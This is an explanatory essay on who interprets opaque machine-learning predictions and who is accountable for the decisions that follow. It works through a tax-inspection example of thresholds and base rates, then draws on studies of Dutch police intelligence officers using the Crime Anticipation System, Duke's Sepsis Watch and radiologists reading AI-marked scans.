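# Who should interpret opaque machine predictions, and who is accountable for the decisions

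## How a prediction becomes a decision

A machine prediction is an estimate, computed from data, of something not yet established about a particular case, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. Most current systems use machine learning, in which a program searches past cases for patterns and applies those patterns to new ones. The output may be a probability, a score, a label or a marked image, and it has no effect by itself. *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk's paper on governments' use of these systems, describes two ways a score can come to affect somebody's life. A rule can turn it into a decision automatically, or it can advise a person who then decides. In the second case, somebody has to interpret the output for the case at hand, often without being able to see how the model arrived at it.

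Organisations have given the job of interpreting opaque predictions to very different people. The Dutch police placed intelligence officers between the model's makers and the colleagues who act on its predictions, and nurses have played a similar role in hospitals. Radiologists read the scan that the model has marked and sign the diagnosis themselves. Social workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score when they screen reports about children, and American judges see one when they set bail or pass sentence. Health insurers have predicted how long patients will need care and had a physician review the case. The German credit agency SCHUFA does much of the interpreting of its own scores. Amsterdam involved residents in the debate over a model for detecting welfare fraud.

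### From tax records to a score

Suppose a tax office wants help choosing which returns to inspect. One return comes from a self-employed plumber, and several people will have made choices that affect her before any inspector opens her file.

Somebody has to choose what to predict. The tax office would like to know who is cheating, but its records hold only the results of past inspections, so a policy official, probably with a data scientist's help, chooses a stand-in such as "an inspector found more than €1,000 of unpaid tax". This stand-in is called the target variable. De Laat (2017) argues in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* that choosing one is subjective. In his example of university admission, someone must decide which past applicants count as "fit" for education, and if that person is prejudiced against women, the data contain wrong labels from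 the start. The tax office has a similar problem because inspectors found unpaid tax only where they looked. If they have always looked hardest at trades that take cash, plumbers will appear in the records as worse offenders than consultants whom nobody visited.

The office then decides whether to use only its own files or buy more data from a broker. De Laat warns that data need reinterpreting when they move from one setting to another. He gives the example of pharmacies' prescription records, which insurers bought to predict health risks. A cheap, coarse variable such as a postcode may help to predict unpaid tax but also correlate with ethnicity, so deleting it removes useful information along with the bias.

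Then developers build the model. They may work for the tax office, which is the deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its own work), or for an outside provider. De Laat compares their work to engineering because many of the methods take the best available step at each stage without guaranteeing the best model overall, so developers must judge when a model is good enough. They also need judgement when the outcome is rare. If 2% of taxpayers evade tax, a model that labels every return honest will be right 98% of the time but will never find an evader. Developers therefore count a missed evader as a worse error than a false alarm, or they change the training data by removing honest returns or adding copies of dishonest ones. In doing so, they judge which mistakes matter more, perhaps without anyone at the tax office having discussed it.

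Once in use, the model gives the plumber's return an estimated probability of 0.12.

### Setting the threshold

Before an inspector can act on an estimate of 0.12, someone must decide how high a probability justifies an inspection. The usual rule is to act if the estimated probability exceeds a threshold, τ (tau). The plumber's return would go to an inspector if τ were 0.10, but not if it were 0.20.

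Where should τ lie? Let *a* stand for the harm of inspecting an honest taxpayer and *b* for the harm of leaving an evader alone. If the probability of evasion is *p*, inspecting carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *a*, because the taxpayer is honest with probability 1 − *p*. Leaving the return alone carries an expected harm of *p* × *b*. Inspection does less harm when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *a*, that is, when *p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

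The right-hand side is the threshold, τ. If the two errors are equally bad, τ is 0.5. A threshold of 0.10 makes sense only for an office that considers a missed evader nine times as bad as a needless inspection. An office with the opposite priorities would set τ at 0.90.

Tax records cannot determine *a* and *b*, however many there are. The office can use them to estimate how many honest people a given threshold will select, but whether it is right to inspect those people for the sake of the revenue is a value judgement. The treasury bears one of the losses and the plumber bears the other. Managers may well avoid the question by inspecting as many returns from the top of the list each year as their staff can handle. This is workable, but it still assigns a loss to each error, and the assigned loss now changes with the hiring budget.

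The right threshold also depends on the action it triggers. A letter asking for receipts does little harm to an honest plumber, but freezing her refund for six months might do a lot. If the office sets τ for the letter and a later manager uses the same flag to freeze refunds, then even with an unchanged model, the threshold is too low.

All of this assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 12% of returns with an output of 0.12 involve evasion. Training on an altered mix of cases distorts the probabilities. A model trained on data in which half the taxpayers were evaders will overstate everyone's probability until someone adjusts its outputs to match the evasion rate in the real population.

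### What "high risk" leaves out

Suppose the model screens 10,000 tax returns, 200 of which (2%) involve evasion. It correctly flags 80% of those 200 and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Evaded tax | Did not evade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,140 returns the model flags, 160 belong to evaders, which is 14%. Most people expect a much higher figure from a model that "catches 80%" of evaders. The figure is low because the base rate, the share of evaders among all taxpayers, is low. The model catches 160 of the 200 evaders, but it also wrongly flags a tenth of the 9,800 honest taxpayers, which adds 980 returns.

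The model is still of some use. A flagged return is seven times as likely as an average return to involve evasion, and only about one in 220 unflagged returns does. But the share of flags that are correct depends on how common evasion is. With the same error rates, two thirds of the model's flags would be correct if 20% of taxpayers were evaders, and 89% would be correct on a test set made up half of evaders and half of honest taxpayers. A provider could truthfully advertise the 89% figure to a tax office whose inspectors will then find no evasion in six out of seven flagged files.

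The inspector may see none of these numbers. Whoever designed the screen replaced every output above τ with the words "high risk", so the plumber's 0.12 looks the same as another taxpayer's 0.85. From the label, the inspector cannot tell how probable evasion is, what the model predicts (fraud, say, or any underpayment above €1,000), where the threshold is or who set it. He also cannot tell whether the flag adds anything to what he already knows. If the model gave weight to the plumber's cash income, and the inspector takes that same income as confirmation of the flag, he has counted one fact twice. He will learn from experience only slowly, because he sees how flagged cases turn out but rarely hears about the 40 evaders the model missed.

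*Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) describes how a numerical score was put into words at the sentencing of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin. The court had ordered an assessment by COMPAS, a commercial program that rates the likelihood of further crimes on a scale from one to ten. The judge told Loomis that the assessment identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could examine how the program had produced the scores, because the company treated its method as a trade secret.

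### Three sources of opacity

Secrecy of that kind is only one reason why a reader may be unable to tell why a model gave its output. Jenna Burrell distinguished three such reasons in a 2016 paper. *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises them as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and a "cognitive mismatch" between the mathematics of machine learning and human ways of reasoning. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes Burrell's distinction to matter because each reason calls for a different remedy.

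Concealment is the simplest problem to remedy in principle. Chesterman points out that a court can order a company to produce what it is hiding. But there can be good reasons for hiding it. If the tax office published the signs its model uses, evaders would learn to avoid them. De Laat concludes from this and similar concerns that oversight bodies should see everything but the general public should not. A plumber who wants to know why she was chosen may find this unsatisfying, even if he would also grant her an explanation of her own case.

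An expert can help when people lack the technical training to understand a system. Judges and governments routinely call on experts, so Chesterman sees little new for the law in either secrecy or ordinary complexity. His concern is with systems that are opaque by nature.

Some models are hard to understand even when people can inspect them. A single decision tree is easy to follow because one starts at the top and answers a question at each fork until reaching a result. De Laat describes how developers gained accuracy by training up to several hundred trees on varying samples of the data and combining their votes, so that no single tree accounts for the outcome. Neural networks, which pass the inputs through layers of weighted connections, are harder still to follow, and even a printout of every weight would not explain the result. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses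 the philosopher Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity, where experts may be unable to say how the training data led to the model's settings, and inference opacity, where they may be unable to say why a given input leads to a given output. The plumber's complaint concerns inference opacity, but an auditor who suspects that the model has picked up old inspection habits has to deal with both.

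Writers disagree about how much explanations can help. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that making a system explain itself can address both the user's lack of training and the model's complexity. Chesterman is more doubtful, suggesting that for naturally opaque systems we may need to find new forms of explanation, accept that some decisions have no explanation, or keep machines out of certain decisions.

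A simple model does not solve the problem on its own, though, because opacity depends on the user as well as the system. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) takes this point from Burrell and extends it: a system may be understandable in principle and opaque in practice. Suppose the tax office replaces its neural network with a table of eight questions, each worth a few points. Anyone could add up the plumber's total by hand. But if the inspector's screen still shows only "high risk", or if he has two minutes for each file, the table is as opaque to him as the neural network was. The simple model helps only if the office also shows him the points and gives him time to question them.

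### Following the machine and refusing it

One danger of an opaque output is that its reader may follow it too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, as when the inspector pursues the plumber although receipts in the file explain everything. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the inspector accepts a very odd return.

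*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an older experiment in which correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who worked without the software. They seem to have relied on it for some of the checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds evidence of automation bias with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, though its strength and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their actions. This last factor suggests that making someone answerable for a decision may change how carefully they read the output.

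The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the undue rejection of machine advice. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, an influential 2015 paper found that people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a human's. Other studies found that people preferred the machine. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) tries to reconcile these findings in a meta-analysis of 163 studies and more than 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, and prefer humans when either condition fails. If that is right, a tax inspector with a thousand returns to review and the plumber who filed one of them could easily take opposite views of the same score.

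The same group of people can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the United States Military Academy at West Point with one from the general public. It counted following incorrect advice as automation bias and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion. Aversion was much more common in both samples, at 45.1% and 44.4%, against 9.0% and 3.9% for automation bias. However, the design could not detect omission errors, so it missed automation bias that occurs when the machine gives no advice.

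Overrides are human decisions that depart from what the output recommends. Counting them can mislead an organisation about whether its staff trust the system too much or too little. In the tax example, an inspector who properly examines all 1,140 flagged returns should clear 980 of them, so an override rate of 86% would be evidence of good work. A colleague who upheld every flag would have no overrides but would be wrong 980 times. To tell bias from sound judgement, the organisation has to know how the cases turned out, and the tax office may never find that out for returns that nobody inspects.

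### To whom the decision-maker answers

Suppose the inspector ignores the receipts, the office demands back taxes, and the plumber appeals. Her chance of success depends on contestability, the practical ability to challenge an output or decision and have it changed. It also depends on whether anyone is accountable to the body that hears her appeal.

People use "accountability" for almost anything good in government, as Bovens complains in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union. He proposes defining it narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify what it did. The forum, which might be a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars dispute whether consequences belong in the definition.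 Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" in order to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get wrongs put right.

Transparency alone does not meet this definition. If the tax office published its model's code but no particular body had the task of examining the code and questioning the office, nobody would have been held to account. Consulting taxpayers before the system goes live may be wise, but Bovens classes that as participation rather than accountability, which comes after the fact.

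In the plumber's appeal, the tribunal can question the inspector, but he can truthfully reply that the system flagged the return. He did not choose the target variable, the training data or the threshold, and he may not know who did. Helen Nissenbaum described this problem of "many hands" in computing two decades before de Laat took it up. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when no single person seems to have had both the knowledge and the control that blame requires. The tax office, at least, created some of this gap itself. An official set τ at 0.10, and a rule requiring that official to give reasons to the tribunal would put the choice before a forum.

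Such a forum needs information about how a decision was made. Pamuk describes an American policy of March 2025, "Catch and Revoke", under which the State Department uses an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. The government reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. It did not show the students the evidence against them or explain what part the tool had played, so the students had no specific claim to dispute and the public could not question how officials were using the tool.

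## Intermediaries: Dutch police intelligence officers and hospital nurses

The managers of one police station in a large Dutch city had a computer map showing where burglaries were likely to happen, but they never really looked at it. They left it to intelligence officers, desk staff who acted as intermediaries between the data scientists who had built the forecasting model and the managers who sent out patrols. The arrangement sounds sensible, since the data scientists knew little about burglars and the managers knew little about statistics.

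Lauren Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva describe what happened in *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*. Over 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019, Waardenburg observed the officers for 565 hours and held 33 interviews: 13 with police managers, eight with intelligence officers, seven with data scientists and five with patrol officers. She also did some of the work herself, and eventually showed new colleagues how to use the software. The department had only about 15 full-time staff, but Waardenburg also went to regional and national meetings, where officers from other stations described the same struggles. The researchers gave everyone an invented first name.

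### The Crime Anticipation System

The forecasts came from the Crime Anticipation System, or CAS. The police built it themselves, inspired by the American program PredPol, because they did not want to share sensitive data with an outside company. CAS divided the map into squares of 125 by 125 metres and estimated how likely a given type of crime was in each square at different times. During the study it used 47 predictive variables, of which 28 described past crime, such as the time since the last burglary, and 19 described the population, such as the average house price or the number of one-parent households. The police left out data about individuals to prevent profiling.

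The method was logistic regression, one of the simpler techniques in machine learning. The program multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results:

*s* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₄₇*x*₄₇

It then turns the total into a probability, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), which is near 1 when *s* is high and near 0 when *s* is low. The *x*'s are the square's figures, and the *b*'s are weights that the program sets to make the probabilities fit three years of recorded crime as closely as possible.

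The officers saw none of this, only a map of coloured squares with no reasons given for them. Thresholds determined whether a square appeared and in what colour, with darker colours for higher probabilities.

*Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, explains how the intelligence officers came to interpret the map. Dennis, the data scientist who led the development of CAS, thought that the police chose recruits who were "very eager to act and not very eager to think", so someone else would have to add the why and the how. The job went to a back-office group who had looked things up for colleagues. Dennis said they would collect the data, "print it, put a staple in it and give it to their boss". That work had low status and required no knowledge of technology or policing.

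After a trial in 2015, evaluators from the Dutch police academy proposed giving the intelligence officers a much bigger task. The officers would update the forecasts with local news, such as a burglar's arrest, add information about how burglars usually got in, and explain why a crime was likely in that place. The data scientists agreed, but they saw no need to teach the officers how the model worked. "They just get the maps," one of them said. The officers were therefore being asked to explain forecasts without being told how the model had produced them.

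### Listing every forecast

At first the officers were what the study calls messengers. The managers wanted a weekly overview, so an officer would open the map, choose a type of crime and a four-hour block, look for coloured squares, and type the crime, day, time and neighbourhood into a Word document. A week has 42 such blocks and the station followed four types of crime, so a full overview took 168 selections from a drop-down menu. In the early days a thorough list took a day or two.

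The officers left nothing out of their lists because they did not know why a square had turned red or what the managers needed, and so could not tell which forecasts mattered. Eva, one of the officers, assumed that the managers probably knew why squares turned red, but they did not, and they found the lists too long to use. Rudy, a manager, said that he and his colleagues quickly ignored anything so broad.

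Dennis was also dissatisfied and wanted the officers to "enrich" the forecasts. For example, he suggested that an area might have a drug problem and, since addicts are rarely well-prepared burglars, its houses might have poor locks. This explanation is plausible, but none of it comes from the model.

### Guessing at the reasons

The officers first tried to find out how CAS produced its forecasts. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show the reasons behind each one. Wendy said that even the top three variables would help. Fred said he would suggest patrols if a square was red because many crimes had happened there, but would suggest warning residents to improve their locks if it was red because they were well off.

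The data scientists did not build the tool. Jules, their manager, said that the algorithm did not easily show the reasons for a prediction, and the team claimed that the mathematics probably went beyond human reasoning. They did send the officers a list of the variables that went into every forecast, but the officers could not see from it which variables had mattered in a particular one.

Fred might have been able to get something close to what he wanted. With a plain logistic regression, somebody could take a red square, compare each term *b* × *x* with its value for an average square, and add up the differences separately for the 28 crime variables and the 19 population variables. Fred could then see from the larger sum which kind of information had pushed the probability up. He would not learn the cause, and the split would be rough, because house prices and past burglaries may well be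 related. The study describes the boundary between the officers and machine learning as impassable, and points out that the model rebuilt itself automatically and produced so many forecasts from so much data that even its developers could not follow it in practice. But some of the opacity at this station seems to have come from the way the police had organised the work. The data scientists sat in a different building and met the intelligence officers about twice a year.

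The officers fell back on the police records, which they could search themselves, and some of what they found was useful. CAS often forecast burglaries in the morning. The officers noticed that when residents had been out all day, the burglary report gave a period such as 08:00 to 18:00, and they inferred that CAS was using only the start of it. If they were right, some of the burglaries that CAS counted as morning burglaries had happened in the afternoon. They suggested another way to calculate the times, and two data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method". Another officer wrote that CAS was forecasting car burglaries in places where cars were not allowed. Dennis answered that the location really was a parking area.

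The intelligence officers made more progress with the police, and became what the study calls interpreters. They showed patrol officers printed forecasts and asked about the locks, street lighting and residents in those areas. They learned from the managers to be brief, so they cut the weekly list from an average of 28 timeframes to five and from 56 locations to two. They also added details that might account for a forecast, such as a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts or a street of student houses.

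Some of this editing had consequences that nobody seems to have discussed. The officers deleted burglary forecasts if there had been no burglaries the week before. This made the list more believable, but forecasts that contradict recent experience are the most likely to tell a manager something new. The officers also added suspects because the managers had asked for them. When CAS kept predicting a crime in the same place, Joey would check whether one known suspect was active there and, if so, attach the suspect's name and picture. The police had kept individuals out of the model to prevent profiling, but the officers were adding them to its forecasts by hand.

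The managers were delighted that burglaries fell by 47% in a year. The station won a national award for the drop, and internal messages gave much of the credit to the algorithm. The researchers are more cautious, noting that burglars may have been moving into cybercrime. It is also hard to tell how much credit the algorithm deserves, because if a patrol goes to a red square and no burglary follows, the patrol may have prevented one or the forecast may have been wrong. The managers nevertheless gave the intelligence officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings.

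### Replacing the forecasts

The officers now knew police work well but still could not explain the map. Rick, the head of their department, suggested that they rely on their own expertise, saying that human intelligence was "by definition smarter than algorithmic systems". They asked the local IT desk for an Excel-based tool. It let them store and label police reports, look for patterns and calculate likely times from a weighted average of the periods in past reports. It contained no learning algorithm and made no predictions. The officers liked it because they could see how it arrived at a result.

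The study calls the intelligence officers curators at this stage. Wendy said they spotted a problem first and then checked it against CAS, which they hardly needed any more. Such a check can reassure officers but will seldom correct their mistakes. Joey said he trusted CAS less than the police databases, so a map that conflicted with his view was unlikely to change his mind.

The managers knew nothing about the change. Rick told his staff to "keep these choices away from police management", who only needed a clear recommendation. The officers now showed one slide with a short piece of advice and no source. One such slide recommended testing drivers for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights at certain places. The managers looked at their phones during the presentations and usually followed the advice afterwards. They still talked about CAS, and in one email they announced that they were sending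 a specialised team to an area for two weeks based on the burglary predictions. The data scientists, too, believed that the officers were making the model's forecasts meaningful.

Waardenburg and colleagues noticed in their 2018 paper that the more the police depended on the intelligence officers' judgement, the more strongly they believed the algorithm was objective.

### Influence without understanding

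The officers gained this influence without learning how CAS worked, and it helped them that nobody else at the station knew either. Managers could recognize advice that was short, concrete and sounded like police work, and the officers kept getting better at giving it. But the managers could not tell whether the advice reflected the forecasts or replaced them, and nobody compared the slide with the map.

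If a resident asks why a police team has spent two weeks in her street, the manager who sent it will say that the system predicted burglaries. The data scientists can explain the system, but the intelligence officers wrote the advice, and the manager does not know that he needs to ask them about it. A forum in Bovens's sense would have had trouble working out whom to question, because the officers sat in the meeting and kept their explanation to themselves, with their superior's approval. This was hardly a responsibility gap, since the officers knew exactly what they had done. An auditor who counted how often managers overrode the advice would have found few cases and might have missed the officers' role, because they had already overridden the system before the advice reached the managers.

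The police no longer use CAS. After an evaluation, they decided to phase it out from 1 December 2025, according to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms. The model stopped using neighbourhood statistics after 2022. Its last version used only recent incidents in and around a square and the number of known suspects living nearby.

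When the newspaper NRC reported that the police had quietly dropped CAS, a member of parliament asked why they had used it for so long. Van Weel (2026), the justice minister, replied in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’* that CAS had helped several teams but that its exact operational value was unclear. He said it no longer met current standards, and repairing it would have taken more effort than the benefits justified. He added that the results of prevention are generally hard to measure.

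They are even harder to measure if managers credit a system with advice that comes from somewhere else. The number of stations that worked this way is unknown, but towards the end of the fieldwork the officers at the wider meetings collectively stressed the need to replace the predictions. A fall in burglaries at such a station would be weak evidence for or against CAS.

The minister also assured parliament that CAS indicated risks for areas, never for individuals, and that the police always needed further information and a human judgement before they acted. This may well describe the model correctly, but at the station in the study, police added the names of suspects when they made that judgement.

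### Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital planned to give a machine's warnings to nurses, who had much more professional standing than the Dutch officers. Its system, Sepsis Watch, estimates the risk that a patient will develop sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can destroy organs and often develops within hours. The anthropologist Elish (2018) describes its development in *The Stakes of Uncertainty*. She spent about 20 hours interviewing the people involved and about 15 observing in the hospital before the system went into use, so her account covers what the team planned and feared, but not how the nurses fared afterwards.

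Sepsis is hard to recognise because no single test confirms it and blood cultures take a day or two. One clinician told Elish that the diagnosis often comes down to "gut instinct". Once doctors diagnose it, however, treatment usually follows a standard antibiotic protocol. A sepsis warning therefore has an obvious next step, unlike a red square on a crime map.

The Duke team built its model from the records of 51,697 hospital admissions over 18 months, holding back a fifth of them for testing. The model is a neural network with many layers (a deep-learning model), which makes it harder to interpret than a logistic regression. As new test results, vital signs and medications come in, it calculates a score and sorts the patient into one of four groups: no risk, low risk, high risk or septic. The team wanted the program on a tablet or similar device so that nurses could carry it. Users can follow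 several patients at once, view one patient's score over time, see the latest tests and treatments, put the patient on a watch list and track what has and has not been done.

Much of this work involves deciding which patients to worry about, and the hospital already knew that this could go badly. An older warning system at Duke used a simpler score and sent alerts to nurses, who dismissed 63.4% of them. As with the tax inspector's overrides, we cannot tell from the figure alone whether the nurses were careless or sensible. The clinicians Elish met worried about "alarm fatigue". One doctor explained that a threshold set too low produces so many alerts that people ignore them.

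Suppose a nurse sees a patient move from low risk to high risk and calls the emergency doctor. When the doctor asks why, she cannot say what changed the score, just as Fred could not say why a square was red. But she can read out the latest laboratory results and list the drugs the patient has had, and the doctor can examine the patient. He makes the diagnosis and orders the treatment. The nurse's call may matter a great deal because it influences whom he examines first, but she cannot enter her own diagnosis in the chart and attribute it to the model.

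The nurse can, however, decide not to call the doctor. Dismissing an alert is much like an intelligence officer deleting a forecast, and the doctor may never learn about the alert. So a hospital that wants to know how well the arrangement works has to record the dismissed alerts and find out what happened to those patients.

The Duke team was also more careful than the Dutch police in saying what the model was for. The team said it aimed to manage sepsis care better, not necessarily to reduce deaths. After a silent test period, a project leader told Elish that all they knew so far was that the model could predict a first episode of sepsis in patients admitted to that hospital, before any transfer to intensive care. Other hospitals and wards would need new tests. A nurse who knows this can tell a doctor something useful even though she cannot explain the score, whereas the Dutch officers had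 only a list of variables and a map to work from.

None of this made the model less opaque, and the team did not expect explanations to persuade people. Elish quotes a remark that the human body is a black box too. The team involved nurses, doctors, administrators and the IT department from the beginning. They found that administrators wanted statistics, while clinicians on the wards found particular cases more convincing.

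### A profession of interpreters?

Other scholars had already suggested that interpreting algorithms for other people might become an occupation. In 2020 Kellogg and colleagues wrote about "algorithmic brokers", and Gal and colleagues about "algorithmists". Such intermediaries can help because developers seldom know enough about users' work, users seldom know enough about the model, and few people in either group have time to learn. The Dutch officers found a probable fault in the burglary times because they read burglary reports, which the data scientists apparently did not.

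A more recent Dutch case suggests how a good specialist could help. Probation staff in the Netherlands use a program called OxRec to estimate whether someone will reoffend. In February, NL Times (2026) reported an inspectorate's finding that OxRec had been applying the formula for prisoners to suspects and vice versa. The inspectors also warned that staff might rely on the program too heavily, although the probation organisations are free to depart from its advice. Fazel, one of its developers, rejected a separate criticism that the program relies on old data from Swedish prisoners, and said the model had since been revised for Dutch use. A probation officer who sees one score at a time could hardly notice the swapped formulas, but someone who knew both the formulas and the clients might have.

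Such a person needs access to the formulas. Theories of translation generally assume that a translator understands both sides. The intelligence officers came to understand only one, and the data scientists had assumed from the start that they could do without the other. People in that position, with a manager waiting for something short and clear, are likely to give their own account instead of translating the prediction. Training and better access would help a lot with a model as simple as CAS. But even the developers of a deep-learning model may be unable to explain a particular output, and then a professional title will do little except make the interpreter's guesses sound more authoritative.

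The Dutch researchers want regulation and close monitoring to stop interpreters from moving from translation to substitution. They also want developers and users to learn about each other's work during development. They warn that the officers' access to police records helped them examine the forecasts but also encouraged them to prefer their own conclusions. It is uncertain how far this applies elsewhere, because the Dutch police were hierarchical, their departments worked apart, and their managers disliked detail. Radiologists, for instance, may want as much evidence as they can get and have their own ways of testing an output.

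The officers may have been right to abandon CAS. They knew the neighbourhoods and could check their own tool, and their advice may have been better than the model's, although the study described their work and did not measure this. But they were wrong to let everyone go on believing that the advice came from the algorithm. They could have shown managers whose judgement they were following by putting CAS's prediction and the department's recommendation on separate lines of a slide, though managers who were looking at their phones might not have read the second line. After a year of such slides, the police could also have compared both lines with the burglary reports.

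## Doctors: radiologists who sign the diagnosis

Radiologists are doctors who read X-rays, scans and other medical images and report what they find. A radiologist who uses an AI tool has two advantages over the Dutch police managers. She sees the output herself, and she also has the image the tool used. If the tool circles a spot on a lung, she can look at the spot. She then signs a report that the patient's treatment may depend on.

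AI is more common in radiology than in any other field of medicine. According to Knowable Magazine, about three quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology. The image-reading tools are usually neural networks, which typically produce outputs without explanations.

Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told the magazine that a good tool does not make the doctor redundant. He imagines a tool that detects 95% of the nodules (small lumps) on chest scans, where radiologists detect 90%. Out of 1,000 nodules, the radiologist would find 900. If the tool's misses were independent of hers, it would find 95 of the other 100, for a total of 995, but the total would be only 950 if it missed only nodules that she missed too. Both totals assume that she accepts every correct mark. She must also reject the false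 marks, and with an opaque tool she has to identify them without knowing why it marked each spot.

### Three departments at one hospital

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists using AI tools to make diagnoses at a large American teaching hospital, which they call Urbanside. Starting in January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours over ten months in three departments, where they followed 40 radiologists through over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. The three tools, now several generations old, all used neural networks, had good published results and gave no explanations for their predictions.

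| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CT scan, viewed in thin slices | Eight mammogram images, four of them three-dimensional | One X-ray of the hand and wrist |
| What the tool showed | A circle around a suspected nodule | A star, triangle or plus sign on a suspected cancer | An age in years and months, and "normal" or "abnormal" |
| When the radiologist looked | After her own reading, with one click | After her own reading, with one click | After her own reading, though the result was already in the draft report |
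| How often the two disagreed | In most cases | In a large majority of cases | In about two thirds of cases |
| What she usually did | Investigated, and often changed her diagnosis | Glanced at the mark and dismissed it | Looked at the X-ray again and kept her answer |

Regulatory guidelines required the lung and breast radiologists to form their own judgement before they opened the tool's results. This order gives some protection against automation bias, because a doctor who has already formed a judgement can at least notice that the tool disagrees. The protection was weaker for bone age, where the tool filled in the report before the radiologist opened the case, so she had to avoid looking at the other monitor to form her own judgement first.

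Radiologists in every department were glad when the tool's findings matched their own. One lung radiologist said it put a big smile on his face when the tool, like him, had found nothing. All the radiologists became less certain when the findings differed. In the lung and breast departments, this usually happened because the tool had marked extra places, and the radiologists could not see how these differed from the surrounding tissue. A breast radiologist complained that the tool had marked some specks of calcium but not others that looked identical to her.

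### Questioning a mark

Only the lung radiologists regularly let the tool change their diagnoses. A lung radiologist first searches the whole scan herself, quickly in five-millimetre slices and more slowly in one-millimetre slices. If the tool then circles a white spot she had passed over, she zooms in and scrolls through the neighbouring slices, because a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next while a nodule ends abruptly. She changes the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density. If the patient has had earlier scans, she checks whether the spot was there and whether it has grown. Then she accepts the mark, rejects it, or revises her diagnosis using both her reading and the tool's.

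Lebovitz and colleagues call these steps "AI interrogation practices". The name is slightly misleading because the radiologist never learns why the tool circled a spot. She does find out, as far as the scan allows, whether a nodule is there. The mark shows her where to look, and the evidence she finds there does not depend on the tool. One doctor accepted two of three unexpected circles and overruled the third. Another recognised that both of his circles marked bits of bone protruding into the picture. Doctors who overruled the tool in this way ended up more confident than they had been before they opened its results.

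All this takes time, which the researchers describe but did not measure. The lung radiologists thought it was worthwhile. When the tool failed one afternoon, one of them messaged the technician, phoned him, set the case aside, and then went through the scan several more times before reluctantly writing her report without it. That could be a sign that the tool was useful or that she was growing dependent on it. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that doctors who routinely end up agreeing with a tool may adopt its errors over the years.

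The breast radiologists had much less time. Each read images from more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on a case. After years of seeing marks on old scars and harmless calcium deposits, they dismissed most of them at a glance. One said that she "blow[s] so many things off".

The tool may also have helped breast radiologists with the wrong part of their job. Lung radiologists worried most about missing a nodule, and a circle on the scan helps with that. Breast radiologists worried about missing things too, but they agonised more over whether an abnormality they had already found was malignant. A star on the mammogram didn't help them decide, and it often gave them another spot to assess. One explained that they also couldn't cancel the biopsy of an area that concerned them just because the tool had left it unmarked.

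The bone-age radiologists had been keen to use their tool. They assess children whose growth or puberty is delayed by comparing an X-ray of the hand with a textbook that has one standard picture for each year of age. The tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", which were more precise than any of them could have defended to a colleague. In one case, a radiologist judged a boy's bone age to be eight or nine, while the tool put it close to ten. She tried to find out why, but she had only the same X-ray and the same book, with no neighbouring slices to scroll through. She found nothing new and kept her answer.

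Some of these disagreements may have been harmless. Published tests had found that the tool matched radiologists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of cases, and two readers can differ by a year while both place a child in the normal range. Some of the opacity was avoidable. The researchers discovered that the underlying algorithm could produce a saliency map, a picture showing which parts of the X-ray had mattered most, but nobody had installed this feature at Urbanside. It might have settled the radiologists' argument about whether the tool took the wrist into account, but it might also have misled them. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a research review, cites a study of chest X-rays in which some saliency methods scored only 0.024 to 0.16 for locating the disease, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

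Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that doctors in these two departments either ignored the tool or accepted its results without much reflection, and that such use is closer to automation than to collaboration. That is a fair description of accepting every output, but in nearly all the cases they describe, doctors ignored the output. A doctor who always does so is practising medicine as she did before.

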